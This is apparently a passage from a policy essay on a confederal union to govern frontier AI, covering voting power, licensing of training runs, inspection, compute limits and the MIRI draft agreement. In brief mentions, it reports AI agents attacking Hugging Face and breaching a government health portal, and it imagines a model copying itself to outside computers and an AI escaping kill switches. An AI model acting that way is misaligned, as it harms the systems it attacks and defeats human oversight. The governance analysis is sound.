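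The nine founders in Forethought's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because MacAskill hopes its absence would make China more willing to join. He assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. China and Taiwan could both buy in later, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

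A country that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would count as "in good standing". It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

Each member's voting power would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and lets later members buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them.

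The draft treaty at the end of the note omits the founders' test, which could let the United States make even major decisions alone. Companies may buy equity, but only countries may vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and members counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The draft also treats enforcement as a major decision, so under either version the United States could block any action against itself.

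Forethought adds physical checks on American power. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. This is close to Deudney's concurrent authority, applied to a model instead of a warhead. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He thinks its allies could bargain harder if they formed a group first, since together they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines.

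MacAskill holds all this tentatively and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power when he compares the project with well-regulated private companies. He has grown more hesitant since writing the note, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. China's place in the plan is another reason for doubt. Even if China bought everything on offer to later members, it would have less than half the American share and no founder's rights, and Beijing would probably accept those terms only if exclusion looked worse.

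### An assembly of smaller states

Smaller states could also start without an invitation. Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, take their model from the American states. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention. That convention met in Philadelphia the next year and wrote the constitution that replaced the failing Articles of Confederation. The constitution was to take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

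For AI, about seven diverse states would draw up a process and attract dozens more. They would then hold an assembly whose charter would become binding if 65 per cent of the participating states ratified it. The United States and China could join at any stage, perhaps with moderately more voting power. Members would also share a public-private AI laboratory, meant to give states a reason to join before the superpowers do. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* estimates that the laboratory would cost more than $15 billion.

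The same proposal would at first weight votes by population and economic output, but it gives no formula. If each counted for half, China would have roughly 17 per cent of the world's votes and the United States roughly 15 per cent. The United States would be unlikely to welcome that share when Forethought's proposal would give it 52 per cent.

The American precedent is also less encouraging than it looks. The Constitution bound only the states that ratified it, and the last holdout was tiny Rhode Island, which gave in only in May 1790, days after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. An AI assembly would have to win over the world's two strongest states. The Philadelphia convention also created a federation, so founders who wanted a confederacy would have to use its procedure to reach a different result.

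Guerreschi has since changed his approach. In 2024 he wrote in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* that his group was close to gathering five to seven states. By January 2025 he wanted to give the United States, China and other powerful states more weight in the assembly. Around the end of 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which he runs, announced a "strategic pivot" from engaging many states to persuading the people who influence Trump. He now argues that even a perfect treaty among 100 nations would not matter unless the United States and China signed it.

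The results of one campaign with a budget of about $7,500 a month cannot show that this approach will not work. The Finnish and Norwegian call attracted 32 states without either superpower. A group of that size could go beyond a request and set testing standards for any company that sells AI in its markets. Like the EU's AI Act, these standards would not cover models kept for use elsewhere.

### A treaty for nearly everyone

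Ryan would rather begin at the United Nations. He wants the General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI capability, and he wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards. A body with broad legitimacy would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that governments have failed at something similar, but takes that failure as a reason to start early. Negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work.

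His plan does not specify how the members of such a body would vote. Forethought expects a UN-led AGI project to be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, but also to be less feasible and to involve more concessions to authoritarian governments.

A treaty with nearly 200 parties is also hard to change. *Article XIV* of the draft treaty accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this by separating technical changes from fundamental ones. A majority of an executive council could change specific definitions and methods. An amendment to the main text would need the support of a third of the parties to be formally considered, and a single vote against it would defeat it.

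The split makes sense because technical limits on AI go out of date quickly. But it would also let a council majority loosen or tighten the treaty considerably by redefining its terms, without an amendment. Governments would therefore fight hardest over council seats.

### Whether a shared danger can replace an enemy

In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that federations begin as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to extend their control without conquest, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression. Those who accept it give up some independence because they too fear the threat or want a share in the gains. Riker considered these conditions necessary, though not sufficient. Critics have questioned some of his cases, including his claim that Nigeria federated in 1954 under threat from Kwame Nkrumah's Ghana.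 Others have pointed out that threatened states often just form an alliance, and that Riker did not explain why some federate instead.

States give up less in a weak confederacy than in a federation, so a smaller threat might be enough to make them join. But a dangerous technology does not unite states the way an enemy does. Allies who quarrel while an army approaches may all lose, whereas a member that defects from an AI agreement may gain a commercial or military lead, at least until something goes wrong. The danger also comes from laboratories that the members themselves want to keep.

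VOA reports that after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents may have helped bring about the US-China dialogue agreed in September, but the dialogue does not limit anyone's AI. A far worse accident might persuade the two governments to go further, or it might lead each to blame the other's companies.

A coalition of democracies would meet Riker's condition most easily, because it has China as an outside rival. But members who had joined out of fear of China would be reluctant to admit China later, and they might lose interest in the union if the rivalry faded.

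### One state one vote, weights and vetoes

If every state has one vote, Tuvalu counts for as much as China. Most UN agencies work this way, but powerful states rarely let such a majority bind them. They expected to be outvoted in the General Assembly and made sure that its resolutions would not be binding, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). That survey is rough and relies partly on conversations with language models. A unanimity rule protects every member from the majority but lets any one of them block a decision.

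Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. The International Monetary Fund bases its weights mainly on the size of members' economies and requires 85 per cent of the votes to change its rules or members' quotas. The United States is the only country with more than 15 per cent, which gives it a veto over such changes in practice. The Fund's rules do not name the United States as a veto holder, whereas the UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council.

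A double majority requires a vote to pass two separate counts. The Council of the European Union usually needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, which protects small states, and those in favour must represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, which protects large ones. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, uses a more elaborate version. Its council divides members into groups such as investors, exporters and developing countries, and a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the council plus a majority in each group. The United States has never joined the Authority. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted votes, though American opponents have also objected to royalties and lost sovereignty.

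The main precedent for an American majority is Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat's founders based votes on estimated use, mainly international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen important matters it needed another 12.5 per cent, which it could not reach without some European votes. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

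Founding Intelsat took only two years. The American government negotiated with a small group and kept the UN out, partly because developing countries were likely to want one vote per state. The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes, however heavily it used the system. Forethought's AGI treaty would also be temporary, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But by then the project might have given the United States a lead that later agreements could not undo.

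Forethought also notes that AGI would matter more to armies than satellites did, and that the United States depends more on its allies to build it, which would give them more bargaining power. Intelsat could also ignore outsiders. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite system in 1971 that did Intelsat little harm, but a rival frontier AI project could defeat the purpose of a union that exists to prevent dangerous development. Intelsat also owed much to the Cold War, as Riker would have expected. The American government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union and had less reason to support Intelsat once that rivalry ended. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

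### How votes turn into power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the 1960s, the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring influence by counting how often a member is decisive, meaning that a group wins with the member's votes and would lose without them. Suppose a union has four members, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes.

If a decision needs 51 votes, seven groups can win: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. A is decisive in five of them, B and C in three each, and D only in BCD, which makes twelve decisive positions in total. B has 50% more votes than C but no more power, because replacing one with the other never changes whether a group wins.

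If a decision needs 71 votes, only ABC, ABD and the full group can win. A and B are each decisive in all three, and C and D in one each, which makes eight decisive positions in total.

| Member | Votes | Power at a quota of 51 | Power at a quota of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| B | 30 | 3/12 | 3/8 |
| C | 20 | 3/12 | 1/8 |
| D | 10 | 1/12 | 1/8 |

At the higher quota, A and B each have a veto, and C has half the power it had before, although its votes haven't changed. Proposals are also harder to pass. The four members can vote yes or no in sixteen combinations, of which seven pass a proposal at a quota of 51 but only three at 71. A union led by the United States and China would probably resemble the higher-quota case, since neither would want the other to outvote it with the help of smaller members.

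A small member can have a vote but no power to change the outcome. In the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, Luxembourg had one vote from 1958 to 1973, while the other five members had two or four each. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number. In Forethought's project, every member except the United States would likewise have no power to change the outcome of ordinary decisions.

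Banzhaf's index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. If D always voted with A, the pair would control 50 votes, and no proposal could reach a quota of 51 without them, so A would gain a veto. Chinese negotiators would therefore want to know both how many votes each country holds and how often Britain or Japan votes against the United States.

### Seats for companies and citizens

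A council without the AI companies would lack much of the knowledge it needs. But if the companies had votes, they would help decide the limits on their own work, and their votes could become extra votes for the United States and China. Forethought would let companies share in the profits but not in the decisions. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, from Guerreschi's campaign in 2024, would give them a larger role. It invites the first AI laboratories, along with the first seven states, to agree on the assembly's initial rules and receive temporary advantages for joining early.

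A private company created by Congress, Comsat, managed Intelsat's satellite system and also cast the American vote. Telecommunications carriers held six of the fifteen seats on Comsat's board, the public held six, and the president appointed the other three. The 1973 agreements transferred management to Intelsat itself over several years. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, keeps industry in a minority. Forethought counts five seats for donor countries, five for developing countries, and one each for vaccine makers, civil society and research institutes. An AI council could copy Gavi's balance, or let companies speak without voting.

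Most plans give citizens an even smaller role. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticises *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, for treating the public as people elites must protect from catastrophe. In a confederacy, citizens normally act through their governments, which works badly where a government does not answer to them. An elected world chamber would have the same problem, because a government that does not hold free elections would in effect choose its country's delegates.

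Guerreschi and Savio suggest citizens' assemblies, and they want the new organisation to bring literacy and internet access to everyone within a few years, since more than three billion people lack one or the other. Providing both is far beyond the remit of a union that governs a single technology. The union could more easily run a panel of citizens, drawn by lot from every member state, with the right to read inspection reports and make the council vote again on a decision. Some governments might punish panellists who embarrassed them, so the union would have to let panellists speak anonymously or give them somewhere safe to live.

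## How the common body's own power is divided and limited

A citizens' panel could make the council vote again, but it could not stop a determined majority. Republican writers therefore also divide power among separate organs. In a union that limits frontier AI, a council would make the rules, an inspectorate would find out what developers are doing, and a court would hear appeals. Some plans add a joint laboratory to build advanced AI, which would be the hardest to restrain.

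### Pettit on domination among states

Pettit extended his idea of freedom as non-domination from citizens to states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). By his standard, even a well-intentioned inspectorate dominates member states that have no effective check on it. Pettit assumed that states would persist. To limit domination among them, he relied on shared institutions in which they would have to justify themselves to one another, and on alliances among weaker states.

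In Pettit's view, a state has a full claim to non-domination only if it represents its people and does not dominate them itself. A dictator who objects to foreign interference may only be protecting his own power. But a union that needs China could hardly give unelected governments weaker rights of appeal, so it would have to protect some governments that would not qualify for protection under his theory.

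In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit proposed a "tough luck" test for domestic government. Citizens who lose a decision should have reason to see it as bad luck, not as the work of someone who controls the system at their expense. For a confederacy, the test raises the questions of whether a weak member can contest a decision and get a real hearing, and whether anyone can overrule the common body. The right to contest does not include a veto, because if Barbados could veto every safety rule, it would have power over everyone those rules protect.

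### Licensing one training run

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, and Barbados, also a member of the union, thinks the run is too dangerous. The table shows one procedure the union could use. It combines parts of several proposals and fills the gaps between them, so no single author has proposed all of it.

| Step | Who decides | Who can block | Who can review | In a deadlock |
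|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The council | A large enough minority of members | The court, if a rule goes beyond the treaty | Limits tighten on a fixed schedule |
| Facts | Two inspection teams | Either team, or a government that keeps them out | A third team | The third team decides |
| Appeal | The court | Nobody, once judges are in office | Members, by amending the treaty | Sitting judges stay until members agree on successors |
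| Emergency halt | Duty officers | The council, by voting to lift the halt | The court, afterwards | The halt expires |

It would be safer for the council to write general rules before anyone applies than to vote on each run separately, because members voting case by case might favour their own companies and obstruct everyone else's. A company would get its licence if the inspectors found that it had met the rules. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) draws a similar line by letting states veto foundational standards but not technical enforcement.

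The council's most important rule would be the computing threshold that decides how the union treats an application. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several proposals. Tolga Bilge's would send the development of models above 10²³ operations to a joint laboratory and prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a figure Meta's 2024 model exceeded. The campaign group PauseAI would begin to regulate only at 10²⁵. A council that can change the threshold can turn an ordinary application into a forbidden one without looking at the model.

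The council can also loosen the limit by doing nothing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the council deadlocked for two years over a limit of 10²⁶, developers could then build a model within the limit that would have needed 10²⁷ when the deadlock began. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by about 9 per cent a month to hold capability steady. The council could adopt such a schedule in advance and require a vote to stop it. Members who wanted looser limits would then have to win a majority, rather than only prevent one as they would under a fixed limit.

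Article III of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book would resolve deadlocks faster. The treaty's executive council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of members present and voting. No single government could block a change, but a small delegation would have one day to understand a technical proposal and would lose its vote if it missed the meeting.

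Once the rules are in place, inspectors have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Before training, they can check the company's security, its plans and the results from its smaller models. A staged licence would let them test the partly trained model and stop the run if the results were bad. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits of models, information security and company governance, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development.

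The tests often leave room for doubt. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Many cases will therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he recommends tests that would convince them, such as a trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, want developers to show that the risk is acceptable. If the tests are inconclusive, the American company gets its licence under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

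Adding a second inspection team would apply Deudney's idea of concurrent authority to fact-finding. Suppose each team approves 10 per cent of dangerous runs and objects to 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both teams must approve | 1% | 19% |
| A third team settles disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |

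Requiring both teams to approve a run is the best protection against dangerous runs, but it stops almost one safe run in five. Adding a third team greatly reduces the number of safe runs stopped but lets a few more dangerous ones through. Extra teams would help much less if they all used the same tests, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A team from a rival country might also object for commercial reasons, so the third team should come from members without frontier laboratories.

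If the inspectors approve the run, Barbados needs a right to appeal even though it is not the applicant. Bayer would give appeal rights to all stakeholders. The judges could review whether the inspectors had followed the rules, disclosed their evidence and avoided conflicts of interest, but could not decide for themselves whether the model was safe. A run like Meta's takes about ten weeks, so a slow court might rule after the model was finished. But if every appeal froze the licence until the ruling, any member could delay any company. Freezing the licence for 30 days and requiring a ruling by then would limit both problems.

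A right to object does little if the common body can ignore the objection. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives an example from the EU. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that member states should handle a matter themselves. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must review its draft, but it may keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposal on collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft, but gave lack of support in the Council as its reason. The parliaments won mainly because more powerful governments also disliked the proposal, and Barbados could not count on such governments to share its objections.

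Members can also disable a court without defying a judgment. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear new cases. Governments that lost a dispute could then appeal to a body that could not hear the appeal. The AI court's judges should therefore stay in office until members agree on successors.

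Some decisions cannot wait for these checks. For example, an inspector might discover halfway through the run that the model was copying itself to outside computers. Bayer proposes a rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board that could convene within hours. But emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Rost's example of a power that ended on time is the Roman dictatorship, which the Senate could grant for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost says this worked because Roman society could enforce its expectation that he would step down, and adds that modern emergency powers have often expanded.

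An AI union could let its duty officers halt a run for 72 hours but not approve one, change the rules or take the weights. Only the council could extend the halt. Under a similar safeguard in *Article III*, some changes take effect provisionally but need the executive council's approval to remain in force. Companies would still need protection against false alarms, which a rival might cause on purpose. A reader of *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, suggested giving the regulator a kill switch and letting companies sue if it used the switch needlessly. The threat of lawsuits would discourage abuse, but it might also make an inspectorate with a small budget hesitate when it had good reason to act.

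### How the existing designs compare

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. The agency would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The founders wanted to limit it to existential risk, but they did not describe a court or other body that could overrule it.

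Ho and colleagues divided the work of governing advanced AI among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance, which could include issuing licences. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or distribute advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project would do safety research. Under this division, the scientists who assess a danger would not also write the rules. But Ho and colleagues grouped functions that fit together and have precedents. They did not design the institutions to restrain one another, and none of the four is a court.

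Another review from that period, the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven types: scientific consensus, political consensus, regulatory coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. Adjudication has no category of its own. Early writers seem to have paid more attention to what an AI body should do than to who should restrain it.

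Miotti and Wasil wanted a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight. According to Scholefield and colleagues, MAGIC alone would develop models above 10²⁴ operations. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with three others, sets out a longer timetable, in which countries would first pass measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD and relies on national regulators who are independent enough of politicians. That independence would be difficult to achieve in China, where the ruling party supervises the regulators.

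The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, is the closest match to the licensing procedure above. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures existed. The institutions could include a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, the laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes.

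Bayer pays the most attention to capture, the risk that powerful states or companies take over the institution meant to control them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. Companies would help regulate access to their models but could not define the risk categories alone. Seats would rotate, and the organisation would publish its audits and invite public comment before important decisions.

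Her main means of enforcement, however, would do little about a training run. She would license application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model. An organisation that broke the rules could lose its API registration and access keys. This would restrict who can use a finished model, but a company could still train one and use it internally. She recognises this problem, listing closed systems among the limits of her plan.

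| Design | Republican features | What is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders (2023) | Outside inspection, narrow remit | No organ that can overrule the agency |
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Scientific advice separate from rule-making | No court among the four institutions |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Democratic oversight of advanced AI | One consortium has a monopoly on the largest models |
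| *Framework Convention* (2024) | Separate council, commission, agency and dispute mechanism | The union would license others while running its own laboratory |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Regulators independent of politicians | Some members' governments would not allow that independence |
| Bayer (2025) | Limited vetoes, appeals, rotating seats, public records | Little control over training or internal use |

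### Several institutions instead of one

Governments could also avoid creating a powerful common body by dividing the work among several institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution faded less than a year after the OpenAI founders' proposal. It predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Separate bodies could work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Governments could include China on some questions and meet only with close allies on others. They could also begin with non-binding promises, since they could not soon agree on treaties for many AI issues.

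The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work because nobody coordinates it. States that dislike one institution can turn to another or create a rival. This already seems to be happening. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in summer 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held an AI summit alongside the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, while China continued to build up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

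Overlapping institutions have a republican advantage, because a great power that captured one scientific panel would still have to answer the findings of another. Overlap does not help much with the American company's application, though, because none of the bodies that met in Geneva can refuse it. If any one of several bodies could grant a licence, the company would go to the most lenient, and if all of them had to agree, the slowest or most hostile would decide. Overlap is therefore better suited to research and incident reports than to licensing, where developers need one final answer.

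### Why a joint laboratory is the hardest organ to check

If the application came from the union's own laboratory, the inspectors would be judging a project that their employers had paid for. The members could help by giving the inspectorate a separate budget and staff, but that would not be enough if the laboratory built an AI far more powerful than anyone else's.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. Its developers must decide whom the AGI should obey, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the entire economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board could still choose to share its power,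 but because nobody could make it do so, the rest of the world would have, in Pettit's terms, at best a kind master.

This argument depends on developers being able to make AGI obey, and on how fast, sustained and concentrated progress is. If competitors caught up within months, or shortages of chips and energy slowed progress, no project would gain that much power. Forethought considers a rapid "intelligence explosion" fairly likely but says nobody knows how far it would go. It also describes the note as work in progress from research its author does not plan to continue.

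Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. Foreign rivals could restrain a project run by one government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A consortium would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain, so fewer outsiders could stop it. Adding members to a joint laboratory therefore strengthens the checks inside it but weakens those from outside, and a laboratory that belonged to every state would have no outside check.

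Forethought still prefers several governments to one, because the others can resist if one becomes more authoritarian. To support limiting control to democracies, it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. A republican should not accept this argument, because people in Barbados would be no less subject to the coalition's power if it represented many people elsewhere. They would also have no way to make a board with a superintelligence keep the promises that Forethought's plan makes to outsiders.

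The time limit on Forethought's arrangement might not help either. A Roman dictator had to return to a society that could punish him for overstaying his term, whereas the board of a successful AGI project might face nobody who could make it step down. Forethought's fuller plan includes kill switches outside the board's control and model weights divided among the members. These would be better protection, but only if the AI had not already found a way around them.

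A confederacy that wanted to stay weak could do without its own frontier AI laboratory. It could instead run something like the AI Safety Project described by Ho and colleagues. They warn that such a project might not get enough access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Private companies and national governments would remain the only developers of frontier models, so the confederacy would depend even more on its inspectors.

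### When the authority is more capable than its overseers

A union might also give an AI system some of its official power, for instance to verify whether members are complying. Rost imagines an AI that is far more capable than any human institution and at least tries to do its job. Its mandate would be limited, and humans could override it and would have to renew its authority periodically. Rost applies six tests to this AI, after first trying each one on a familiar institution.

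| Test | Existing example | The problem with a far more capable AI | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Software used in criminal sentencing | People may be unable to follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its performance for themselves | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (people can correct it or shut it down) | Roman dictators | It would have to accept limits that it could escape | Technical progress, perhaps |
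| Non-domination | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself gives it unchecked power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) | National parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Each success is a reason to hand it more work | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

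Rost concludes that the AI fails the tests of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience for structural reasons. He also finds that checks that now work separately would start to fail together. A central bank that explains itself poorly still has to answer to legislators, who can judge whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders. Legislators who could not evaluate an AI's work would have trouble understanding its reasons, questioning its decisions or knowing when to replace it. A union could therefore formally have a council, a court and an inspectorate but lose all three safeguards at once.

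One objection is that Rost built the result into his tests, which come from democratic and republican theory and require people to be able to understand and contest their rulers. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but an AI that by definition outperforms everyone at almost everything was always likely to fail tests that depend on human judgement. Rost also grants that better research tools could solve the legitimacy problem if the AI's reasoning is merely hard to see, and not beyond human understanding.

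A confederacy would face a milder version of these problems early on. Its inspectors would probably need AI to search training code and computer logs that no team of people could read in time. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, and rival members could each supply one. A member without frontier AI, such as Barbados, would still have to trust systems supplied by others.

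In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a program that predicts reoffending to inform a sentence but not to determine it, with warnings about the program's limitations. An AI court could likewise let an AI system point inspectors to a suspicious training run, but refuse to uphold a penalty unless experts chosen by the accused member could check the evidence. Weak members could then contest the system's findings, though some violations that only an AI could recognise would go unpunished.

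## Limits on AI development and how they would be inspected

A court can judge only the evidence that inspectors bring it, and inspectors need a limit to check against. A union could limit the chips that states and companies hold, the data centres that house those chips, the training runs for new models, or the deployment of finished models.

| What the union limits | Why that helps | What it misses |
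|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few factories make them, so members can count them | Chips sold or smuggled before the count began |
| Data centres | Large ones are hard to hide | Small sites that work together, and what the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Training is the step that creates new abilities | Models that already exist, and methods that need less computing |
| Deployment | It keeps a dangerous model away from the public | Use inside the developer's own company, and stolen or published copies |

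Two of these limits would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A limit on training would no longer have applied because the company had already built the models, and a limit on public release would not have applied to an internal test.

Most plans limit the size of training runs and track chips to enforce that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work). Four set a size above which training would be illegal, ranging from 10²⁴ operations in the strictest to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, in the two loosest. The limits differ so much partly because nobody can yet predict how dangerous a model will be from the size of its training run.

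### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Scher and colleagues draft an agreement led by the United States and China, with fifteen articles and commentary.

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a member would have to report the run in advance, let inspectors examine the code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal, though the union's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, because developers could otherwise keep improving them. Meta's 2024 model took 38 times as much computing as the draft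 would allow. MIRI set the limit low because it expects better methods to make small runs more powerful.

The draft measures hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022. Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared buildings and register them. MIRI's timetable, in an appendix, allows two years to find the smallest of these clusters, so many members would probably miss the deadline. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

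The draft would also ban research into ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, to spread training across undeclared sites, or to design more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. MIRI thinks this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though it estimates that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

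From a republican point of view, the research ban is the most troubling part of the draft. The line between a general improvement and a particular application is vague, and the head of the technical body could move it immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, but the draft has no court where a researcher could challenge it. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea but sees no alternative, because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on computing.

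### How quickly a limit on computing goes out of date

MIRI assumes that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, a twenty-seventh as many.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

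| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in three years for a run that takes 10²⁶ today | Time until the same run needs only 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 years |

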